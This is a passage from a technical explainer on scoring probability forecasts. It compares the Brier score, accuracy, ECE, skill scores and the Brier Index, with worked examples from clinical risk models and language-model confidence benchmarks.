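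To limit the score to thresholds between 5% and 20%, the evaluator raises every forecast below 5% to 5%, lowers every forecast above 20% to 20%, and computes the Brier score. The evaluator then subtracts the score that a perfect forecast would get after the same treatment and divides the difference by the width of the range.

The choice of thresholds can also reverse a ranking of models in data from real patients. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk of breast cancer exceeds a threshold, which guidelines and researchers put at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores, Schiff and colleagues compared four risk models, including one they had adjusted for decisions at 2%. The adjusted model had the worst Brier score over all thresholds (0.0415, against 0.0263 for each of the others) but the best between 1.66% and 3% (0.000545 against 0.000662).

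Zhu and colleagues prefer a smooth weighting of thresholds to a fixed range, because patients differ. A younger patient, with more years to gain from cancer surgery, might choose it at a 10% risk of progression, and an older one only at 20%. A predicted risk of 15% should then lead to surgery for the younger patient but not the older one. Zhu and colleagues weight the thresholds with a bell-like beta distribution, for example one that peaks at 12.5%, where a missed case is seven times as bad as a false alarm. The curve should be narrow if the relative harm of the two errors is similar across patients, and wide if it varies or the analyst is unsure of it.

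The smooth version requires someone to choose the width of the curve, and Flores, Schiff and their co-authors doubt that clinicians can do so. They think clinicians can more easily name a lowest and a highest plausible threshold. But a score limited to a range of thresholds is no longer strictly proper. With a range of 1.66% to 3%, forecasts of 10% and 90% get the same score, just as forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same accuracy. The smooth version remains strictly proper as long as every threshold keeps some weight, so it is the safer choice when the score also has to encourage honest reports.

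### Models with constant confidence

The simplest case in which accuracy and the Brier score part company is a model that states the same confidence q for every answer. Its Brier score is the expected score from the previous section, with the share of right answers, a, in place of the belief p:

B = a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q² = q² + a(1 − 2q)

Yang and colleagues use this formula to explain why Brier scores favour more accurate models even when their confidence is no better. They also measured how often rankings of language models reverse when accuracy is held equal.

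| Accuracy | Always 50% | Always 75% | Always 90% | Always 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.2625 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.2125 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.1625 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.1125 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

At q = 1 the formula reduces to 1 − a, so the Brier score of a model that is always certain is its error rate, and ranking such models by Brier score gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Below q = 0.5 the relation reverses. A model that always states 30% gets a worse Brier score as it gets more answers right, because 30% is further from 1, the value for a correct answer, than from 0, the value for a wrong one.

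Two models that each state a constant confidence can rank differently on Brier score than on accuracy. A model with 80% accuracy that always says 100% has a Brier score of 0.20, while one with 75% accuracy that always says 75% has a better score of 0.1875. For a given accuracy a, the best constant confidence is a itself, which gives a Brier score of a(1 − a). A model calibrated this way therefore beats the 80% model if its accuracy is above about 72.4%.

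Either ranking can be the right one, depending on whether the user can decline to act on doubtful answers. Someone who has to use every answer without checking it is better off with the model that is right 80% of the time. Someone who can decline may be better off with the other model. For example, if a wrong action loses 0.9 and a missed opportunity loses 0.1, it is worth acting only on answers that are more than 90% likely to be right. Over a hundred answers, the first model's user acts on all of them and loses 0.9 on each of the 20 wrong ones, 18 in total. The second model's user never acts and loses 0.1 on each of the 75 right ones, 7.5 in total.

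For yes/no events, accuracy and the Brier score constrain each other. If a probability above one half counts as predicting yes and one below as predicting no, a correct prediction has a squared error of at most 0.25 and a wrong one has at least 0.25. With accuracy a, the Brier score must therefore lie between (1 − a)/4 and 1 − 3a/4, so an accuracy of 80% allows anything from 0.05 to 0.40. Conversely, the error rate is at most four times the Brier score, so a Brier score of 0.05 guarantees an accuracy of at least 80%.

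These limits don't apply to a model's confidence in its own answers, because a model can give a right answer and state a confidence of 0%.

### Wrong answers that score better than right ones

With three or more possible outcomes, a right call can have a worse squared error than a wrong one, which can't happen with two. Suppose the first of three classes is the true one, and model A gives probabilities of (0.49, 0.51, 0) while model B gives (0.34, 0.33, 0.33). Only model B gives the true class the highest probability, but model A has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.520 against 0.653 when summed over the classes. Model A also has the lower log penalty, 0.71 against 1.08.

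Ahmadian, Ghatee and Wahlström (2024) use this example, with the classes in a different order, to argue in *Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks* that the usual scores are defective. They are concerned with model selection, because developers often save a classifier at several points during training and keep the version with the best score on held-out data. If the score can rate a wrong answer above a right one, developers could keep the wrong version. Ahmadian et al. call a rule "superior" if every right answer scores better than every wrong one.

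Adding a fixed penalty of 1 − 1/K to every wrong answer, where K is the number of classes, makes the Brier score superior. With three classes the penalty is 0.667, so the first model's score rises to 1.187 and the second model has the better score. The average penalised score is the average Brier score plus 1 − 1/K times the error rate. Since the error rate is proper and the Brier score is strictly proper, the sum is strictly proper, and forecasters still have no reason to misreport.

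The proof needs care with ties. If a tie counts as right for every tied class, a forecaster can avoid the penalty by giving all classes the same probability. A forecaster who believes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) would then have an expected penalised score of 0.953 for reporting that belief, but only 0.667 for reporting equal probabilities. In a later solo paper, Ahmadian shows that a fixed tie-breaking rule restores strict propriety.

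Ahmadian also found that the published penalty is larger than it needs to be. The worst Brier score that a right answer can have is 1 − 1/K, for an even spread. The best that a wrong answer can have is 0.5, for a near-tie between the true class and one other. Any penalty greater than the difference, 1/2 − 1/K, is enough to make every wrong answer score worse than every right one. For three classes, that threshold is 0.167, while the published penalty is 0.667. The 2024 experiments also used code that divided the Brier score by the number of classes but left the penalty alone. With 13 classes, this had the same effect as a penalty of 12 on the summed scale, where the Brier score itself never exceeds 2, so the code ranked models almost entirely by the number of errors. It is therefore unsurprising that the penalised score was reported to match F1, a measure of correct classification, more closely.

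To measure the penalty's downsides, Ahmadian trained neural networks to classify handwritten digits and small photographs, with ten classes each, then used penalties of different sizes to choose which saved version of each network to keep. The table shows averages over the four settings in which the networks still made many errors. Macro-F1 is F1 averaged over the classes.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Macro-F1 (higher is better) | ECE (lower is better) | Log penalty (lower is better) |
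|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.633 | 0.194 | 1.230 |
| 0.4 (the smallest needed) | 0.640 | 0.208 | 1.235 |
| 0.9 (the published one) | 0.648 | 0.225 | 1.246 |
| 50 (almost a pure error count) | 0.653 | 0.248 | 1.271 |

Selecting with larger penalties produced networks that classified slightly better but gave worse probabilities. Ahmadian formally tested only the step from 0.4 to 0.9, and could not distinguish the gain in classification from chance. A further experiment with 47 classes showed no gain. Choosing the saved version with the lowest error rate worked as well as using the largest penalties, so a developer who wants the most accurate network can select on accuracy.

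There is also a good case that the original score was right about the example. Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that the "wrong" forecast gives the true class more probability, 49% against 34%. It also correctly rules out the third class, while the "right" forecast barely differs from a blind guess. A user who prepares for the first class whenever its probability exceeds 40% would be prepared after the "wrong" forecast but not after the "right" one.

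A penalty also makes the score jump at near-ties. Moving a forecast from (0.499, 0.501, 0) to (0.501, 0.499, 0) changes the Brier score by 0.004, but the published penalty adds or removes 0.667. Reporting accuracy and the Brier score separately gives readers the same information as their weighted sum and also lets them see which of the two has changed.

### What published papers report

Most researchers who evaluate yes/no classifiers report accuracy or a ranking measure and leave out the Brier score. For *A Consequentialist Critique*, Flores and colleagues used the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to record the measures used in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy appeared in 55.8% of the relevant papers at ICML, a general machine learning conference, and in 61.3% at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability.

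At CHIL, a conference on machine learning in health, 33.6% of papers reported accuracy and 78.8% reported AUC-ROC. AUC-ROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher probability than a randomly chosen negative one. It depends only on the order of the probabilities, so halving them all would not change it. The Brier score, the log penalty and similar rules appeared in fewer than 15% of papers.

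The researchers argue that this is the wrong way round, because most classifiers support separate decisions about individual cases, with costs that the developer knows only roughly. Accuracy suits decisions with a single known threshold of one half, and AUC-ROC suits allocating a fixed number of places, such as intensive care beds. A second, stronger model confirmed the pattern of measures, but the researchers checked only a handful of papers themselves. They found the counts for accuracy and AUC-ROC reliable, but those for some other measures were partly a matter of judgment. For example, one paper had arguably used mean squared error only to train its model, not to evaluate it.

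## Theory and simulation: what a single Brier score mixes together

A Brier score depends on both the forecaster and the events. Someone who forecasts easy events badly can get a better score than someone who forecasts hard events as well as possible. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts, which can be used to distinguish such cases.

### Murphy's decomposition

Murphy sorted forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability and showed that

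B = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

With n_k forecasts in group k, a stated probability of q_k, a share f_k of events that happened in that group, and an overall share f (the base rate), the parts are

miscalibration = Σ (n_k/N) × (q_k − f_k)²
resolution = Σ (n_k/N) × (f_k − f)²
uncertainty = f(1 − f)

Miscalibration is the squared gap between the confidence stated in each group of forecasts and how often the event happened in that group, so zero is best. (Meteorologists call this term "reliability", which is confusing because lower values mean more reliable forecasts.) Resolution is larger when outcome rates differ more between groups, and it lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes.

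Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to fifty events, of which 35 happen, and 30% to another fifty, of which 10 happen.

| Stated probability | Events | Happened | Squared gap from stated probability | Squared gap from base rate (45%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 35 (70%) | 0.01 | 0.0625 |
| 30% | 50 | 10 (20%) | 0.01 | 0.0625 |

Miscalibration is 0.01, resolution is 0.0625 and uncertainty is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. The Brier score is therefore 0.01 − 0.0625 + 0.2475 = 0.195, and averaging the hundred squared errors gives the same result. Accuracy is 75%, from 35 correct yes calls and 40 correct no calls.

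Murphy's proof was long, but Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a very short one. The proof compares the scores of three sets of forecasts for the same events. In this example, they are the forecaster's own forecasts (0.195), a recalibrated set that replaces 80% with 70% and 30% with 20% (0.185), and a constant forecast of the base rate (0.2475). Miscalibration is how much recalibration lowers the score, 0.195 − 0.185. Resolution is how much lower the recalibrated set scores than the base rate, 0.2475 − 0.185. Miscalibration minus resolution plus the base-rate score equals the original score, because the 0.185 and 0.2475 terms cancel.

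*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* proves that every proper score splits into three parts in the same way. For the log penalty, the example gives 0.0270 − 0.1325 + 0.6881 = 0.5826.

Recalibration improves the Brier score in this example but leaves accuracy at 75%, because it moves no forecast across one half. Miscalibration reduces accuracy only when the stated probability and the true frequency are on opposite sides of one half. If the forecaster had given the second group 55% instead of 30%, resolution would still be 0.0625, but accuracy would fall to 45%.

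Resolution measures how much information the forecasts contain about the outcomes, even if the stated probabilities are reversed. Prati and Johari give the extreme case of a forecaster who states 0% for everything that happens and 100% for everything that doesn't. Resolution is then as high as it can be, because reversing the forecasts would make them perfect, but miscalibration is 1, the Brier score is 1 and accuracy is zero.

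### Calibrated but useless

A forecaster who states 45% for all hundred events has no miscalibration and no resolution, so the Brier score is the full 0.2475. The forecaster who used 80% and 30% is ten points off in both groups but scores much better, another case where the better-calibrated forecaster has the worse Brier score. In general, a forecaster scores better than the base rate when resolution exceeds miscalibration, and *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) defines a useful forecast this way.

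### Perfect forecasts can score badly

Outside a simulation nobody knows a patient's true risk, so nobody can tell what score a perfect model would have got. Hoessly therefore simulated groups of 300 and 1,000 people with known risks. Some of the risks came from artificial distributions. Others came from models of smoking and osteoporosis fitted to a US health survey in which 26.3% of people smoked and 7% had osteoporosis. The simulation drew an outcome for each person, then scored forecasts that either equalled the true risks or missed them in a controlled way. It repeated this 5,000 times per setting. These are the results for 1,000 people:

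| True risks | Forecasts | Median Brier score | Middle 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100% | Perfect | 0.167 | 0.154–0.179 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100% | Random errors of up to 20 points | 0.179 | 0.165–0.193 |
| Bunched towards 50% | Perfect | 0.200 | 0.189–0.211 |
| Smoking | Perfect | 0.168 | 0.156–0.181 |
| Smoking | 10 points too high | 0.178 | 0.169–0.188 |
| Osteoporosis | Perfect | 0.054 | 0.045–0.065 |
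| Osteoporosis | 10 points too high | 0.064 | 0.057–0.073 |

The osteoporosis model that overstates everyone's risk has a far better score than the perfect smoking model, because most people's osteoporosis risk is close to zero and their outcomes are easy to predict. The osteoporosis model scores only slightly better than predicting a 7% risk for everyone, which would score about 0.065.

Brier scores are comparable only on the same questions, even when the base rates match. Half of the people have the event both in the group whose risks are spread evenly and in the group whose risks bunch towards 50%, but the noisy forecasts for the first group score better (0.179) than the perfect forecasts for the second (0.200). Skill scores, which the next section covers, adjust for the base rate but not for how the risks spread around it.

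A Brier score of 0 is the wrong target for events that are partly chance, as the perfect forecasts also show. When risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p(1 − p) averages one sixth, so a perfect forecaster scores 0.167 in the long run. A score of exactly 0 requires every forecast to be 0% or 100% and correct, and Hoessly would suspect a mistake in the analysis. On questions with fixed answers, though, a model that knows every answer can score 0 while reporting its confidence honestly.

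A Brier score close to the one from always forecasting the base rate is also ambiguous. The model may be poor, or the true risks may all be similar, so that even a perfect model could score only slightly better. For osteoporosis, perfect forecasts improve on that score by only about 0.011.

Hoessly also compared forecasts that were always ten percentage points too high with forecasts that were randomly ten points too high or too low, with equal probability. With evenly spread risks, both had a median Brier score of 0.176, against 0.166 for perfect forecasts. In Murphy's decomposition, the constant bias adds 0.01 of miscalibration and loses no information. The random errors mostly cancel among people who receive the same forecast, so they leave calibration almost intact but reduce resolution by about 0.01. Subtracting ten points removes the constant bias, but no recalibration can remove the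 random errors.

### A model's confidence in its own answers

For events in the world, all forecasters on the same questions face the same outcomes, so they share the same uncertainty term. For a model's confidence in its own answers, the outcome is whether the model was right, so the base rate is its accuracy:

B = miscalibration − resolution + a(1 − a)

The uncertainty term is 0.24 for a model that is right 60% of the time and 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time, even if both answered the same questions. This difference gives more accurate models the advantage described in the previous section. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for predicting when language models will fail, calls the Brier score inconvenient for comparing models for this reason.

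The term a(1 − a) is also symmetric around a = 0.5, so a model that is right 10% of the time starts from 0.09, the same as one that is right 90% of the time. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a perfect Brier score. *PredictaBoard* therefore combines accuracy with predictability in its main measures.

### How ECE differs

ECE resembles Murphy's miscalibration term, except that it averages absolute gaps instead of squared ones. The forecaster who used 80% and 30% has an ECE of 0.10. ECE leaves out resolution and uncertainty, so a constant forecast can have a perfect ECE.

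ECE changes with the choice of bins partly because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. Suppose 50 events have a forecast of 62% and 26 of them happen, while another 50 have a forecast of 68% and 39 of them happen. The first forecast is ten points too high and the second is ten points too low, but in a bin from 60% to 70% the average forecast and the frequency are both 65%, so ECE is 0.

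Small bins cause the opposite error, making calibration look worse than it is. If a perfectly calibrated model states 70% for ten answers, it will usually not get exactly seven right, and the average gap between its accuracy and its stated confidence is about 0.11. With a hundred answers, the average gap is still about 0.04. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so these chance differences do not cancel across bins. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the resulting bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models and can lead developers to choose the wrong recalibration method. It also found that bins holding equal numbers of forecasts gave more accurate estimates than bins of equal width.

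Murphy's parts have the same weakness, although the Brier score itself does not. If a model never states the same probability twice, each group holds one event, and its observed frequency is 0 or 1. Miscalibration then equals the whole Brier score and resolution equals uncertainty, whatever the forecasts. Evaluators avoid this by binning the forecasts, but the three parts then no longer combine to give the Brier score. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008) tests this on 4,928 forecasts of whether the tropical Pacific would be warmer than usual. The Brier score was 0.19, but with a single bin the three parts combined to 0.25. Both miscalibration and resolution grew as the number of bins rose from one to ten. Adding two terms, for the variation of the forecasts within each bin and its relation to the outcomes, makes the total equal the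 Brier score again.

### Why ECE is not a proper score

A forecaster can lower the expected ECE by misreporting. For example, a forecaster may know that two independent events have chances of 60% and 40%. If the forecaster reports those chances, each event is alone in its bin, where the frequency can only be 0 or 100%, and the expected ECE is 0.48. If the forecaster states 50% for both, the events share a bin. ECE is then 0 when exactly one of them happens, which has a 52% chance, and 0.5 otherwise, for an average of 0.24. Misreporting halves the expected ECE but worsens the expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.25.

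*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) considers events whose true chances lie anywhere between one third and two thirds. An honest forecaster who knows the chances never states the same number twice, so without binning their ECE is at least one third, however many events there are. The ECE of a forecaster who always states 50% shrinks towards zero as the number of events grows. The Brier score favors the honest forecaster, who scores about 0.241 against 0.250 for the one who always states 50%.

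The paper also constructs a calibration measure that rewards honesty. It splits the probability scale at a random point, sums forecast minus outcome on each side, and adds the squares of the two sums. It then divides by the square of the number of forecasts and averages over all splitting points. Its expected value, much like the Brier score's (q − p)² + p(1 − p), is the sum of a part that honest reports reduce to zero and a part that reports can't affect. The second part shrinks as forecasts accumulate, so a calibrated forecaster ends up near zero, whereas no forecaster of chancy events gets near zero on the Brier score.

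This works when the forecaster states all the probabilities before seeing any outcomes. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that when outcomes arrive after each forecast, no measure can be exactly truthful and also reliably separate calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones. According to *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025), when a question has several answer options, applying a truthful yes/no measure to the model's reported confidence does not guarantee a truthful measure.

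### Whether to report calibration separately

Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, argue that evaluators should not report a separate calibration measure, because a proper score already counts the harm that miscalibration does. They think reporting ECE beside accuracy only creates conflicts, since the reader still doesn't know which system to use when one has the better ECE and the other the better accuracy. They accept calibration measures as a tool for developers, who can easily fix miscalibration by adding a recalibration step. For that purpose they recommend "calibration loss" (Siegert's version of the miscalibration term), which measures how much this step improves a proper score.

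*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this view. It compares dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, each pairing a classifier with a tabular or image dataset. Methods that sort probabilities into bins ranked well on ECE with fifteen bins, but on some benchmarks they made the Brier score worse than it was without recalibration. The paper therefore ranks methods by how much they improve the Brier score. Relabeling a model's probabilities can't add information, so any improvement must come from better calibration, and any loss of information counts against the method.

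The counterargument is that a proper score doesn't show why a model did well. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) notes that complex models can get low losses through high accuracy rather than good calibration. Hoessly recommends reporting measures of calibration, ranking and clinical usefulness next to the Brier score. For example, the osteoporosis model that is ten points too high never predicts a risk below 10%, so a doctor who treats everyone above 9% would treat every patient. Yet its Brier score is only 0.01 worse than it would be if the predicted risks were correct.

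Reporting calibration is useful even if nobody can change the system, contrary to what Ferrer and Ramos say, because a doctor who knows that a model's probabilities are ten points too high can subtract ten points. But they are right that calibration shouldn't decide which model is better, since a constant forecast would often win. Reporting the Brier score with its miscalibration term lets readers compare models and also see how miscalibrated each one is. The two numbers are on the same scale, whereas ECE is on a different one. If a model might state the same confidence every time, it also helps to report the spread of its confidence values, as Yang, Tsai and Yamada do by giving how many different values each language model used and how much they varied.

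### How chance enters a score from few questions

With 300 people instead of 1,000, the middle 95% of Hoessly's runs gave scores from 0.144 to 0.190 for the perfect forecasts of evenly spread risks and from 0.156 to 0.203 for the forecasts with random errors, so the ranges overlap heavily. In another setting, with 300 people and true risks between 0 and 20%, perfect forecasts scored worse than forecasting the group's observed base rate for everyone in 6% of runs.

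Scoring two forecasters on the same questions removes some of this noise, because both face the same outcomes, but the worse forecaster can still win by chance. Suppose each event has a 50% chance, and one forecaster correctly states 50% while another states 60%. The second forecaster's score is better by 0.09 on every event that happens and worse by 0.11 on every event that doesn't, so the second forecaster wins if more than 55% of the events happen. The chance of that is about 35% with 25 events, 14% with 100 and 2% with 400. If the second forecaster's error were five points instead of ten, it would take about four times as many questions to tell the two apart with the same certainty. Questions that share a cause, such as several about one election, provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions.

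Chance also affects the parts of Murphy's decomposition. A perfectly calibrated person who gave 80% to fifty events and 30% to another fifty would still have a measured miscalibration of 0.0037 on average, because the outcomes vary. More than a third of the 0.01 in the worked example could be due to chance.

Hoessly recommends publishing a bootstrap interval with every Brier score. The evaluator draws questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. Repeating this many times shows how much the score varies. To compare two models, the evaluator can do the same with the difference between their scores on each question. A review that Hoessly cites found that studies of clinical prediction models had a median sample of 1,250, but a quarter had 353 or fewer.

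## Inverted and rescaled Brier scores as companions to accuracy

Higher accuracy is better but a higher Brier score is worse, which makes the two awkward to print side by side. To make them easier to compare, evaluators subtract the Brier score from 1, divide it by the score of a reference forecast, or take its square root. Subtracting it from 1 never changes which stated confidence gives the best expected score. Dividing by a reference score can change this slightly, and taking a square root can change it a lot when there are few questions.

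### One minus the Brier score

The inverted Brier score is 1 − B. Like accuracy, it ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The report that minimizes expected B also maximizes expected 1 − B, so stating one's true confidence is still the best strategy.

If a model always states 100% confidence, its Brier score B equals its error rate, so its inverted score, 1 − B, equals its accuracy. Any difference between the two numbers therefore comes from answers given with less than full confidence. The three models that each got seven answers out of ten right all have an accuracy of 0.70, but their inverted scores are 0.70 for the one that was always 100% confident, 0.79 for the one that was always 70% confident, and 0.981 for the one that was 90% confident when right and 20% confident when wrong.

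Compared with stating 100%, stating a confidence q raises the inverted Brier score by 1 − q² on a wrong answer and lowers it by (1 − q)² on a right one. The model that always states 70% gains 0.51 on each of its three wrong answers and loses 0.09 on each of its seven right ones. Its net gain over the ten questions is 0.90, which raises its average score from 0.70 to 0.79.

Hedging can also bring the inverted score below accuracy. For a constant confidence q, the inverted score exceeds accuracy a by (1 − q)(1 + q − 2a), which is positive only if q is above 2a − 1. A model with 90% accuracy that always states 75% has an inverted score of 0.8875, slightly below its accuracy, because its stated confidence is too far below its accuracy.

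The main danger of 1 − B is that readers may mistake it for the percentage of right answers. The table shows how much the two can differ.

| Accuracy | 1 − B if confidence is always 100% | 1 − B if confidence always equals accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.8125 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.91 |

In the right-hand column, a model that guesses blindly among four options and reports 25% confidence scores better than a model that is right 70% of the time. *ConfidenceBench* counts refusals and unreadable responses as random answers at 25% confidence, so that models can't gain by refusing hard questions. A model that refused every question would still get an inverted score of about 0.81. A model could reach 1 by deliberately giving wrong answers at 0% confidence, a problem the next section discusses.

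How closely 1 − B follows accuracy depends on the model's confidence when it is wrong. In their work on ranking reversals, Yang and colleagues prove that the Brier score is a linear function of accuracy if the average and spread of confidence stay fixed among right answers and among wrong ones. If a model states 90% confidence when right and 20% when wrong, 1 − B is 0.96 + 0.03a, where a is accuracy, and doubling accuracy from 35% to 70% adds about 0.01. If it instead states 80% when wrong, 1 − B is 0.36 + 0.63a, and the same doubling adds about 0.22.

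For events in the world, rare events make the inverted score look good, just as they do the Brier score. For example, always stating 5% for events that happen 5% of the time gives 0.95. The usable part of the scale is also narrow, because always stating 50% gives 0.75. The five representative models that Yang and colleagues tested on Prophet Arena had Brier scores between 0.18 and 0.22, or inverted scores between 0.78 and 0.82.

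When a question has several possible outcomes, subtracting the summed Brier score from 1 gives a scale from −1 to 1. *FutureSim* (2026), a benchmark that replays world events to test AI agents, uses this scale. Its worked example asks which team will win the 2026 Super Bowl. A forecast of 55% for the Seattle Seahawks, who won, 25% for the Chiefs and 10% for the 49ers scores 1 − 0.2025 − 0.0625 − 0.01 = 0.725. A forecast of 55% for the Chiefs and 15% for the Seahawks scores below zero, so the agent would have done better to abstain and score 0.

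On this scale, a forecast that spreads probability evenly over K outcomes scores 1/K, the same as the accuracy of a blind guess. An honest forecaster's expected score is the sum of their squared probabilities. This can't exceed their largest probability, which is their expected accuracy. With probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the expected score is 0.38 and the expected accuracy is 0.50. Anyone comparing an inverted score with accuracy therefore needs to know which Brier scale it came from.

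### The Brier skill score

The Brier skill score measures improvement over a reference forecast:

Brier skill score = 1 − B / B_ref

The skill score is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one no better than the reference, and negative for one who is worse. A value of 0.2 means that the Brier score is 20% lower than the reference's. If the reference is a constant forecast of 70%, which has a Brier score of 0.21, the three models with seven right answers have skill scores of −0.43, 0 and 0.91. The always-certain model has the negative score because it does worse than the constant forecast, although its inverted Brier score is 0.70.

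Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 yes/no questions from the prediction market Kalshi and reported accuracy, the Brier score and the skill score. The reference forecast for the skill score was 40%, the share of questions that resolved yes.

| Model | Accuracy | 1 − B | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.773 | 0.057 |
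| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.653 | −0.446 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.654 | −0.437 |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 65.3% | 0.567 | −0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.661 | −0.407 |

Always stating 40% confidence would give an inverted score of 0.76, so Claude's 0.773 is only slightly better, as its skill score of 0.057 shows.

The large negative values probably come from a misread instruction more than from bad forecasting. Nel asked for the probability of a yes. GPT-5.2-XHigh gave a number of at least 50 on 299 of the 300 questions, yet 65% of its yes/no answers were right, compared with the 40% it would have got right by always answering yes. It must often have answered no and given its confidence in that no, which the formula scored as confidence in a yes. Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 also gave surprisingly few numbers below 50. A skill score doesn't correct for the model and the evaluator meaning different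 things by q.

#### Choosing the reference

The same forecasts can have a high or low skill score depending on the reference. *GenCast* (2023), which describes an AI weather model, uses a single worldwide probability of the event as its reference, taken from the evaluation data. This reference is easy to beat for events such as a nearby cyclone, since anyone with a map of where cyclones occur could beat it.

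Forecasters who can't tell one occasion from another can still get different skill scores. For an event that happens 5% of the time, always stating 5% gives a skill score of 0, and always stating 50% gives −4.3. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, call a score equitable if all constant forecasts have the same expected score. They prove that no score that averages over individual forecasts can be both equitable and proper. They consider propriety more important, and suggest either requiring a forecaster to beat the best possible uninformed forecast or dropping the word "skill" and comparing scores.

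#### When honesty stays optimal

If the evaluator fixes the reference in advance, for example by using the frequency of rain over the previous thirty years, B_ref doesn't depend on the outcomes being forecast, so the skill score is a straight-line function of B and is strictly proper. If the reference is the base rate of the sample itself, as with Nel's questions and GenCast, the score is proper only in the limit of a very large sample. Jolliffe and Stephenson point this out, and the result goes back to Murphy in 1973.

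Suppose a forecaster believes that each of ten independent events has a 70% chance. If nine of them happen, the reference score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and if five happen, it is 0.25. Because the rescaled score divides by the reference score, the same squared error lowers it almost three times as much when nine happen. High forecasts have smaller errors in those cases, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting about 73% instead of 70%. (This leaves out the 3% of cases in which all ten events come out the same way and the formula divides by zero.) The change raises the expected score by only about 0.006. With a hundred events the best report is 70.4%, so the impropriety hardly matters for a benchmark with hundreds of questions.

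#### Perfection out of reach

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, raises a more practical objection. A skill score is the share of the possible improvement that the forecaster achieved, but achieving all of it would require knowing every outcome in advance, which nobody can do for chancy events. Even perfect forecasts can therefore get skill scores that look poor. In Hoessly's simulations, the median scores of forecasts that gave the true risks imply a skill score of about 0.33 for evenly spread risks, 0.20 for risks bunched towards 50%, 0.17 for osteoporosis and 0.13 for smoking.

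Wheatcroft also shows that skill scores are biased in small samples. If two systems make equally good forecasts of a quantity, the expected squared-error skill score of one against the other is −2/(N − 2) for N forecasts, instead of 0. That is −0.25 with ten forecasts and −0.02 with a hundred. The Brier skill score can be biased too, as an empirical example shows. Wheatcroft suggests reporting the difference between the two systems' scores instead, which has no such bias.

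A skill score is more attractive for a model's confidence in its own answers. The natural reference is a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy a, so B_ref is a(1 − a). Pacchiardi and colleagues use a related rescaling by Winkler to compare predictions about language models of different accuracy, with 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always stating the model's average success rate. Suppose one model has 90% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.08, and another has 60% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.18. Their skill scores are 0.11 and 0.25. The second model's confidence does more to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, even though its Brier score is more than twice as high, and lower is better. The skill score therefore adds information that accuracy doesn't contain, but it has to be reported with accuracy because someone who read only the skill score would pick the less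 accurate model.

### The Brier Index

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. In 2026 Kučinskas and colleagues at the institute introduced a new headline number for it:

Brier Index = (1 − √B) × 100%

At the time, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and the best AI systems had 0.103. The institute complained that nobody could say whether 0.086 was good or whether the gap of 0.017 was large, because the units are squared probabilities. Decision-makers also found it counterintuitive that lower was better. On the new scale, superforecasters scored 70.6% and the best AI systems 67.9%.

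The score 1 − √B is 100% for complete certainty in the right outcome every time, 50% for always stating 50%, and 0% for complete certainty in the wrong outcome every time. No linear rescaling can produce all three values, because the Brier scores at those points are 0, 0.25 and 1. The inverted score, 1 − B, gives 75% for always stating 50%. The formula 1 − 2B gives 50% for that case, and only stating one's true confidence gives the best expected score, but the worst possible score is −100%.

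A forecaster would get an index of 70.6% by stating 70.6% for every event that happens and 29.4% for every event that doesn't. Kučinskas and colleagues warn that this index doesn't mean 70.6% of calls were right. Their imaginary forecaster, who states only 51% or 49% and is always on the right side, has an index of 51%. The model that is certain of all ten answers and gets seven right has an index of only 45%. The index also doesn't adjust for base rates, so always stating 5% for events that happen 5% of the time gives an index of 78%.

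#### Is it proper?

The original post described the index as strictly proper because it rises whenever the Brier score falls. A reader objected in the comments that this isn't enough, and that only straight-line transformations are sure to preserve propriety. The Forecasting Research Institute agreed and withdrew the claim in an addendum dated 5 March 2026.

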